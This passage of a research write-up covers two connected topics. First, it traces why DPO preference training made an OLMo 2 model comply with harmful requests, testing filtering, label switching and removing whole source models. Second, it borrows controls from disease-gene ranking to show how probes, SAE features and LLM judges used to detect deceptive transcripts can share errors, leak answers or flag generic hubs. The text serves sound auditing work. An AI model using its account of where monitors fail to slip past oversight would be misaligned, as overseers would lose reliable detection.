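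| Direction, 30,000 pairs filtered | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| Direction, 30,000 pairs switched | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| Random, 30,000 pairs switched | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Filtering kept the improvements in mathematics and instruction-following. Needless refusals rose slightly, but that could be chance. Switching lowered the mathematics score by about four points and increased needless refusals. Switching randomly chosen pairs did almost the same damage, so the damage comes from reversing so many labels and has little to do with which pairs were selected using the direction.

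### Was the fault in four source models?

The largest reduction came from removing whole sources. For each of the 20 models that wrote responses, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of its accepted responses that appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair involving any of the four models with the largest shares, and retrained.

They did this with several rankings, including one that scores a pair by its similarity to the nearest of the 150 exemplars instead of to their average. The appendix gives the number of accepted responses each model wrote, and adding these up gives a minimum for the number of pairs removed:

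| Ranking used to choose the four models | Accepted responses they wrote | Harmful replies after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest exemplar | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Direction | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Language-model judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| Gradients | 49,159 | 3.28% |

The best result, 1.17%, is an 85% reduction. It is doubtful that the method identified four bad sources, because the filter removed so much data. The four models wrote the accepted responses in a quarter of all the pairs, three times as many pairs as in the largest of the other filtering tests. The total removed was higher, because the filter also dropped pairs in which one of the four had written only the rejected response. If they wrote a fifth of the rejected responses in the remaining pairs, the total would be about 150,000 pairs, or 40% of the data.

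Xiao and Aranguri did not test removing four random sources or 150,000 random pairs, so the effect of removing that much data is unknown. The amount removed probably isn't the whole explanation, because the retrained model scored 74.2 in mathematics, so DPO was still working well, and the harmful rate did not consistently fall as more accepted responses were removed.

The four models were also only moderately over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs. InternLM-2.5-20B was the most over-represented, with 1.44% of its accepted responses in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% for the whole dataset. More than 98% of the pairs discarded by removing it were therefore outside the top 3,000.

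Style may have influenced which source models the activation-based rankings picked. DPO trains a model to write more like the accepted responses in general, for instance by using more bold text. The change-in-behaviour vectors probably include some of that shift, which would raise the scores of pairs whose accepted response came from a model with a frequently preferred style. Consistent with this, the appendix figures show that all the source models picked by the direction or by the nearest exemplar wrote more accepted responses than the average source model, while all four picked by the judge, which doesn't use activations, wrote fewer.

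The strongest argument against blaming a few faulty sources is that removing either of two lists of models, with none in common, cut harmful replies by more than half. The list chosen using the direction contained two InternLM and two Gemma models, while the judge's list contained models from the Yi, Tulu, Mistral and MPT families. The flaw more likely came from the grading, which favoured compliance over refusal in pairs from many sources. If so, removing any large group of models that often appear in such pairs would help.

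Two further experiments could test this. One would remove four randomly chosen sources with a similar number of pairs. The other would remove only the pairs from the suspect sources in which a harmful answer beat a refusal. If the second worked as well as removing the sources entirely, a team could keep most of the data.

### Other models and other behaviours

The retraining experiments cover one model family and one behaviour, mainly because few developers publish the data and checkpoints needed for such experiments. Bhalla and colleagues found a related problem when they used DPO to train four Llama and OLMo models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. All four models refused harmful requests less often after the training. Ai2, which publishes Dolci, reports that Bhalla and colleagues traced part of this drop to pairs in which the accepted response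 encouraged compliance.

In that study, changing the reward that training maximises was a more effective repair than filtering and gave more consistent results. The team added or subtracted a score for the concept they wanted to control. Filtering can only remove what the model would learn from the data, but a large enough change to the reward can make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO.

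Filtering can also fail after it has removed the obvious examples. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to remove pairs involving questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. An earlier stage of training had included many more such stories, and the team suspects that ordinary fan fiction in the remaining pairs was enough to strengthen the behaviour.

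Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, give a stronger reason not to generalise from the OLMo 2 result. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 example conversations and ranked the examples by their contribution to seven behaviours, using probes, activations, gradients and a language-model judge. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% and retraining worked no better than removing a random 10%. The retrained model still told users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained such phrases.

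Refusal was the exception, because filtering reduced it and putting the highly ranked examples back restored it. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, most of the other behaviours appeared but refusal did not. They suspect that the model had picked up those other behaviours earlier, as part of an assistant-like character that almost any chat training brings out.

Unlike Xiao and Aranguri, Rosser and Lee used ordinary fine-tuning examples, which have no rejected response to subtract, and trained a LoRA on a small sample of the data. Even so, the OLMo 2 flaw is a failure to refuse, and refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter, so Xiao and Aranguri may have picked a flaw that is unusually easy to trace to particular examples.

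## Combining several kinds of evidence: the record from disease-gene ranking

Agreement between a probe, an SAE feature and a language-model judge is weak evidence about a candidate if all three can be wrong for the same reason, as with the scores for training data. A team that uses all three will still tend to trust the candidates on which they agree. Geneticists have faced this problem since the 2000s. A family study may narrow the cause of an inherited disease to a stretch of chromosome containing dozens or hundreds of genes. Testing each gene in the laboratory is slow, so researchers rank them by their resemblance to genes already known to cause the disease. They call the principle guilt by association, meaning that genes which interact or share characteristics are more likely to share a function. *A Survey of Gene Prioritization Tools for Mendelian and Complex Human Diseases* (Zolotareva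 and Kleine, 2019) puts the number of published ranking tools at about a hundred.

Genetics is a useful comparison because later research can eventually show whether a ranking was right. If a tool ranked candidate genes for a disease in 2013 and a laboratory linked one of them to the disease in 2015, anyone can check how high the tool ranked that gene. AI auditors have few past rankings they can check this way.

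Disease-gene ranking is only an analogy for ranking AI behaviours. Developers retrain models, so a failure may vanish or change form before anyone checks the ranking, whereas a gene doesn't change when people study it. AI exemplars are also often manufactured, like the instructed lies used to train deception probes, so they can share quirks of the method that produced them. Geneticists mostly don't have this problem, because known disease genes come from real patients.

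### One ranking per source

*Gene prioritization through genomic data fusion* (Aerts, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2006) introduced a tool called Endeavour. The user supplies a list of candidate genes and some known disease genes as exemplars. Endeavour ranks the candidates separately by each of up to 12 data sources, including published abstracts, protein interactions, DNA and protein sequences, and the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do.

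How Endeavour scores similarity depends on the data source. For gene activity across tissues, it correlates the candidate's profile with the exemplars' average profile. For sequences, it uses the candidate's closest match to any single exemplar.

These scores are on different scales, so Endeavour merges the ranks instead. It divides each rank by the number of candidates, giving a ratio between 0 and 1. If the sources were uninformative and independent, a gene's ratios would be random numbers in that range. Endeavour calculates how likely random ratios are to be at least as good as the ones observed, a method known as order statistics. For two sources, with r₁ as the smaller ratio and r₂ as the larger, this probability is:

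Q = 2r₁r₂ − r₁²

Among 100 candidates, a gene ranked 1st by one source and 60th by the other has a Q of 0.012, while a gene ranked 12th and 13th has a Q of 0.017. The lower Q puts the first gene ahead despite its much worse average rank, so a single outstanding result can move a gene to the top. If a source has no data on a gene, Endeavour leaves that source out and adjusts for the number remaining, so little-studied genes can still rank highly.

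The method's weak point is that it assumes the sources are independent. Suppose one source ranks a gene 10th out of 100. A random gene would have a 10% chance of ranking at least that high. If a second source is just a copy of the first, the gene's Q is 0.01, and converting Q to a p-value (the chance that a random gene would get a Q this low) gives about 3.5%. The chance figure has fallen by almost a factor of three, although the copy added no information.

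### How well Endeavour did

Aerts and colleagues took 627 known disease genes in 29 disease sets. They removed one gene at a time from its set, mixed it with 99 random genes and checked where Endeavour ranked it. The merged ranking had an AUC of 86.6%. When they replaced the disease sets with sets of random genes, the AUC was 48.4%, about what chance would give.

A harder test used ten recently discovered genes, each of which causes a disease on its own. Aerts and colleagues mixed each gene with its 199 neighbours on the chromosome and limited the literature to papers published at least a year before the discovery. The genes ranked 13th out of 200 on average. Six genes that only raise the risk of a disease ranked 40th on average.

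The team also tested new predictions in the laboratory, starting with 100 genes that might become more or less active as a type of blood cell matures. Of the top 20 by an older score, 14 were measurable and two changed more than threefold in activity. After Endeavour reordered the list, 16 of the top 20 were measurable and eight changed that much. Endeavour also ranked 58 genes from a stretch of chromosome that is missing in some patients with facial and other birth defects. When the team reduced the activity of a highly ranked gene, YPEL1, in zebrafish embryos, the fish developed malformed jaws. The blood-cell experiment is better evidence for the ranking because it has a comparison list. The paper describes no zebrafish tests of lower-ranked genes, some of which might also have affected the jaw.

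### Genes that rank high for every disease

YPEL1 ranked between first and third with four sets of exemplars related to the birth defects. With seven unrelated sets, for conditions such as atherosclerosis and Parkinson's disease, its average rank was 16th out of 58. A gene with no connection to those diseases should average about 30th. Seven sets are too few to prove much, but YPEL1 may rank fairly well whatever the disease.

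Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, showed how far such genes can carry a ranking. They made one fixed list of human genes, ordered roughly by how many functions the Gene Ontology gives each gene, and used the same list as the prediction for every function. Its average AUC was 0.90. That figure is circular, since they built the list from the answers, but the list also had an average AUC of 0.76 on 4,069 sets of disease genes from a separate catalogue. It even beat GeneMANIA, a sophisticated algorithm that used protein interactions:

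| Disease | Same list for every disease | GeneMANIA |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Ranking genes by their network connections favours the same genes, because genes with many functions tend to have many connections. Suppose a gene is linked at random to 500 of 20,000 others and a disease has 20 known genes. The chance that the gene is linked to at least one of them is about 40%, compared with 1% for a gene with ten links. The well-connected gene will therefore appear to be involved in many more diseases, even though its links are random. When Gillis and Pavlidis ranked genes only by their number of protein interactions, ignoring which genes they interacted with, the average AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for GeneMANIA using the full network.

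A control with random exemplars, like the one that gave Endeavour 48.4%, can't detect this bias because the removed gene is also random and has no advantage over the other 99. A better control keeps the real disease gene among the candidates but uses exemplars for an unrelated disease. When Aerts and colleagues ran this control for the ten recently discovered genes, their average rank fell to 96th out of 200. This is close to chance, so general popularity doesn't explain Endeavour's success with those genes. But adding a score for how much a gene resembles disease genes in general raised the AUC of the main test from 86.6% to 90.0%, so information unrelated to the particular disease did improve results on that test.

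In *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks* (2012), Gillis and Pavlidis found that a few links between multifunctional genes can account for much of a network's apparent success. A network of just 23 links matched the accuracy of a mouse network with 4.5 million links. They had chosen the 23 using the genes' known functions, so the method could not be used for prediction. But real networks contain many such links, and removing 26 of them from one network lowered its score by 15%. A network can therefore do well at recovering known genes without containing much information about the others. A set of AI exemplars with many near-duplicates would cause a similar problem, because a hidden exemplar would be easy to find from a near-duplicate left in the set.

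Some researchers don't think generic predictions are a fault. In an update to *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis and colleagues (2013) report that Singh-Blom and colleagues listed their top ten candidates for eight diseases and found that almost all of them appeared on at least two lists. Singh-Blom and colleagues argued that this wasn't a problem. Some genes may contribute to many diseases. *Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes* reports that multifunctional genes produce more variants of their product, which suggests that they aren't just better studied.

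Pavlidis and colleagues accept that a generic prediction can be correct, but argue that a biologist would want to know it is generic. One method proposed the insulin receptor as a leukaemia gene, and a researcher might spend a year on it without realising that the method also proposed it for diabetes and other cancers.

### Databases that already contain the answer

When a laboratory links a gene to a disease, the discovery soon appears in abstracts, the Gene Ontology and other databases. Removing the gene from the list of exemplars to test a ranking tool doesn't remove the link from these sources, so the tool is partly looking up the answer.

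Aerts and colleagues saw this risk and repeated their main test without the literature. The AUC fell from 86.6% to 80.5%. Leaving it out may not have removed all the leakage, because other databases draw on the same papers. *Scuba*, a paper on a later ranking tool, gives the example of KEGG, a database of biological pathways that takes some of its information from the medical literature.

A cleaner test checks predictions against later discoveries. In *Candidate gene prioritization with Endeavour*, Tranchevent, Ardeshirdavani and colleagues (2016) made predictions using only data from January 2013 or before, then checked them against 3,854 links between genes and symptoms or traits discovered after that, up to December 2015. The AUC was 81.5%, compared with 88.3% when they tested on known genes from the same catalogue, removing one at a time. In a genome of about 20,000 genes, an AUC of 81.5%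 means that around 3,700 genes rank above the right one on average.

Tranchevent and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage, but some of it could instead arise because genes that took until 2015 to discover are harder to find. *L2-norm multiple kernel learning and its application to biomedical data fusion* found a similar pattern in prostate cancer, where text data ranked known genes well but was not always the best source for newly discovered ones.

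Börnigen and colleagues went further in 2012 by testing eight ranking tools on new disease genes as they were discovered. For six months, as soon as a new gene appeared, they gave the tools the genes previously known for that disease, so there was little time for the discovery to enter the databases. Anyone who repeats the test later has to use data from before the discoveries, as the developers of *Dintor*, another ranking tool, point out. They used data from May 2010 to avoid "knowledge contamination".

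Waiting for new discoveries yields few test cases. Börnigen and colleagues collected 42 genes and, according to Pavlidis and colleagues, could not clearly identify a best or worst tool. If a tool puts half of 42 genes near the top, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 15 percentage points. Guala and Sonnhammer (2017), in *A large-scale benchmark of gene prioritization methods*, argue for large tests on known genes for this reason. A large test with leakage can still help compare algorithms that use the same data, but it will overstate how many new genes any of them would find.

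Testing on later discoveries doesn't remove every bias. If biologists choose to investigate the genes that a tool ranks highly, those genes will dominate the next few years' discoveries, and the tool will look better than it is.

### Hits that recur whatever the question

The generic pattern also appears when the correct answers come from new experiments instead of a database. To study a disease, researchers often compare healthy and diseased tissue and list the genes whose activity differs. Crow, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability of human differential gene expression*, analysed more than 600 such comparisons. They ranked genes by how often each appeared in these lists and used that ranking to predict the results of individual studies. The ranking used no information about the condition being studied, and its mean AUC was about 0.8.

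Stallard (2019), in *Genetic 'usual suspects' identified in researchers' new list*, quotes Gillis, one of the researchers, comparing such genes to a psychic's guess that someone in the audience is called Dave. The guess impresses Dave, but it is almost certain to be right in a large audience. Genes involved in inflammation, for example, are active in both cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Crow and colleagues ran control studies and concluded that the pattern reflects shared biology rather than measurement error. Repeating an experiment therefore won't remove it. Two independent studies of a disease may agree on a list of genes because both picked up inflammation, and a reader could mistake their agreement for strong evidence of something specific to that disease.

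Other researchers now use this ranking to interpret their own results. *Differential and spatial expression meta-analysis of genes identified in genome-wide association studies of depression* looked up its top 12 genes. One had no data, nine scored above 0.73 and might reflect generic processes, and two scored 0.37 and 0.18. Those two are better leads for finding something specific to depression, though the other nine could still contribute to the disorder.

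A newer correction accounts for how much each gene's activity normally varies between people. *Recalibrating differential gene expression by genetic dosage variance prioritizes functionally relevant genes* points out that the usual analysis favours highly variable genes, even though a small change in a tightly controlled gene may matter more. Suppose one gene's activity rises by 2 units and normally varies by 2, while another's rises by 1 and normally varies by 0.2. Relative to its normal variation, the second gene has changed five times as much as the first. The same correction could help with SAE features, some of which vary widely between harmless prompts.

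### Vectors that resemble everything

Rankings based on vectors have a problem similar to that of multifunctional genes. In a large collection of vectors, a few are often among the nearest neighbours of far more vectors than chance would predict. This tendency is called hubness, and the vectors are called hubs. A hub ranks high for many different exemplars, so its high rank for one of them is weak evidence of a specific resemblance.

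A vector can become a hub because it is bland. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part, also of length 1, at right angles to it. Two vectors with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A bland vector, with no individual part, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with every other vector. A candidate that is related to an exemplar, with a cosine of 0.4 between their individual parts, scores only 0.70, so the bland vector outranks it. The same is true for every exemplar in the collection.

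Centring solves this case. The related candidate then scores 0.4, and almost nothing of the bland vector is left to compare. But hubs can remain after centring if many exemplar sets share something else, such as heated language. The "provocative" feature, which ranked first in searches for two different behaviours, may be such a hub.

A team can look for hubs by repeating its search with 50 unrelated sets of exemplars. If there are 10,000 candidates, each has a 1% chance of reaching any one top 100 at random, so it would appear in an average of 0.5 of the 50 lists. A candidate that appears in 20 of them is a hub. Whether to ignore it depends on the question, since a feature that rises with every kind of misbehaviour could still be a good general alarm.

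### How much agreement is worth

Merging several rankings averages out their errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose k scores have equally large errors, with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is:

σ² (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent scores would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

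n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five sources correlated with one another at 0.6 count as only about 1.5 independent sources, or 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6). Adding more sources with the same correlation helps little, because the equivalent number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The correlation that matters is between the detectors' errors. Two good detectors will agree on harmful items because both are right, so a correlation measured over a mix of harmful and harmless items exaggerates how much their errors overlap. For example, the correlations of about 0.4 between some scores for training data came from pools that were half harmful. Measuring the correlation among harmless items only is better, because any agreement on a high score there is a shared mistake.

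Overlap matters even more when someone turns the scores into a probability. Suppose 1% of transcripts are deceptive, and a high score is four times as likely for a deceptive transcript as for an honest one, a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds start at 1 to 99. One high score raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Three independent high scores multiply the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 99, or about 39%. If the second and third scores are copies of the first, the probability is still about 4%.

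Sources that partly overlap give a result between these figures. If the scores are normally distributed, equally accurate, equally high and equally correlated, the combined likelihood ratio is 4ⁿ, where n is the effective number of sources. Three scores correlated at 0.6 are equivalent to 1.36 independent sources, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.6 and a probability of about 6%.

Endeavour's users deal with this problem by leaving out redundant sources, as Tranchevent and colleagues advise. For example, *Multi-Dimensional Prioritization of Dental Caries Candidate Genes*, a study of tooth decay, excluded four databases of protein interactions from the ranking because the next step would use a collection containing the same data.

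### Three detectors built from the same examples

An AI audit can create this overlap without anyone noticing. Suppose a team trains a probe on 20 deceptive transcripts, picks the SAE feature that is most active on them, and puts several of them into a language-model judge's instructions. If most of the 20 transcripts involve a model playing a villain, all three detectors may respond to villains, even though they look like different kinds of evidence. The probe and the feature are also linked because both use the same model's activations.

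Suppose each of three detectors flags 80% of deceptive transcripts and 20% of honest ones, and the pool contains 100 deceptive transcripts and 9,900 honest ones. The team reads only the transcripts that all three flag.

| Overlap between the detectors | Deceptive transcripts flagged by all three | Honest transcripts flagged by all three | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 79 | 39% |
| All three flag the 5% of honest transcripts that are villain stories, but are otherwise independent | 51 | 532 | 9% |
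| Complete | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

In the middle row, combining the detectors loses most of its benefit, even though they are independent on 95% of the honest transcripts. A test on honest transcripts would miss this problem if it included no villain stories.

The team could use ten exemplars to train the probe and the other ten to choose the feature, and give the judge a written definition of deception instead of examples. This would stop chance details of individual transcripts from affecting all three detectors. It wouldn't help if villains were common in both halves, as they would be if the same method had produced all 20. Exemplars from another source, such as lies that users had reported, would reduce the mistakes the detectors share.

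### Borrowing the geneticists' controls

Geneticists guard against generic results mainly by comparing them with a baseline. Pavlidis and colleagues (2012), in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, recommend asking how one could cheat at the prediction task, then counting only improvements over the cheat's score. One can cheat with genes by ranking them by their number of functions or connections. The equivalent for transcripts might be to rank them by length, by heated language or by how often they come up in searches for unrelated behaviours. If the combined ranking has an AUC of 0.85 and the cheat's AUC is 0.80, most of the apparent success is generic.

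A baseline can even reverse which of two results looks better. Gillis and Pavlidis compared a real network with 1,000 random ones in which every gene kept its number of connections. For one group of genes, the real network had an AUC of 0.78 but only narrowly beat the random ones (p ≈ 0.035). For another group, its AUC was just 0.67, yet the p-value was below 0.001. The second result was less accurate but more informative about which genes belonged together.

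The bias is harder to remove than to measure. Giving every gene the same number of connections would hide the bias, but Gillis and Pavlidis expect this would also destroy real information. Data from the relevant context may help. In work that Pavlidis and colleagues describe in their 2013 update, Magger and colleagues gave less weight to the interactions of genes that are inactive in the tissue a disease affects. The AUC rose from 0.82 to about 0.88 for diseases tied to a particular tissue, but only from about 0.83 to 0.845 for all diseases.

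Leaving out a source of evidence during testing guards against leakage. If a language-model judge found the known-bad transcripts in the first place, it will easily recover any that are hidden for the test, much as a literature database recovers a gene that papers have already linked to the disease. The team should leave that judge out of the combined score when testing the score on those transcripts, or test the score on failures that were found some other way.

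A team can also check for leakage by fixing its exemplars, probe, feature and judge's instructions on one day, then testing them only on failures confirmed afterwards. The judge also needs to be a model trained before those failures became public, or it may have read about them. The analogy with genetics is weakest here, because the audited model may change in the meantime. A lower score on the later failures could mean that leakage had inflated the earlier score or that the new version fails in new ways. Running the same detectors on fresh transcripts from the old version would help to distinguish these explanations.
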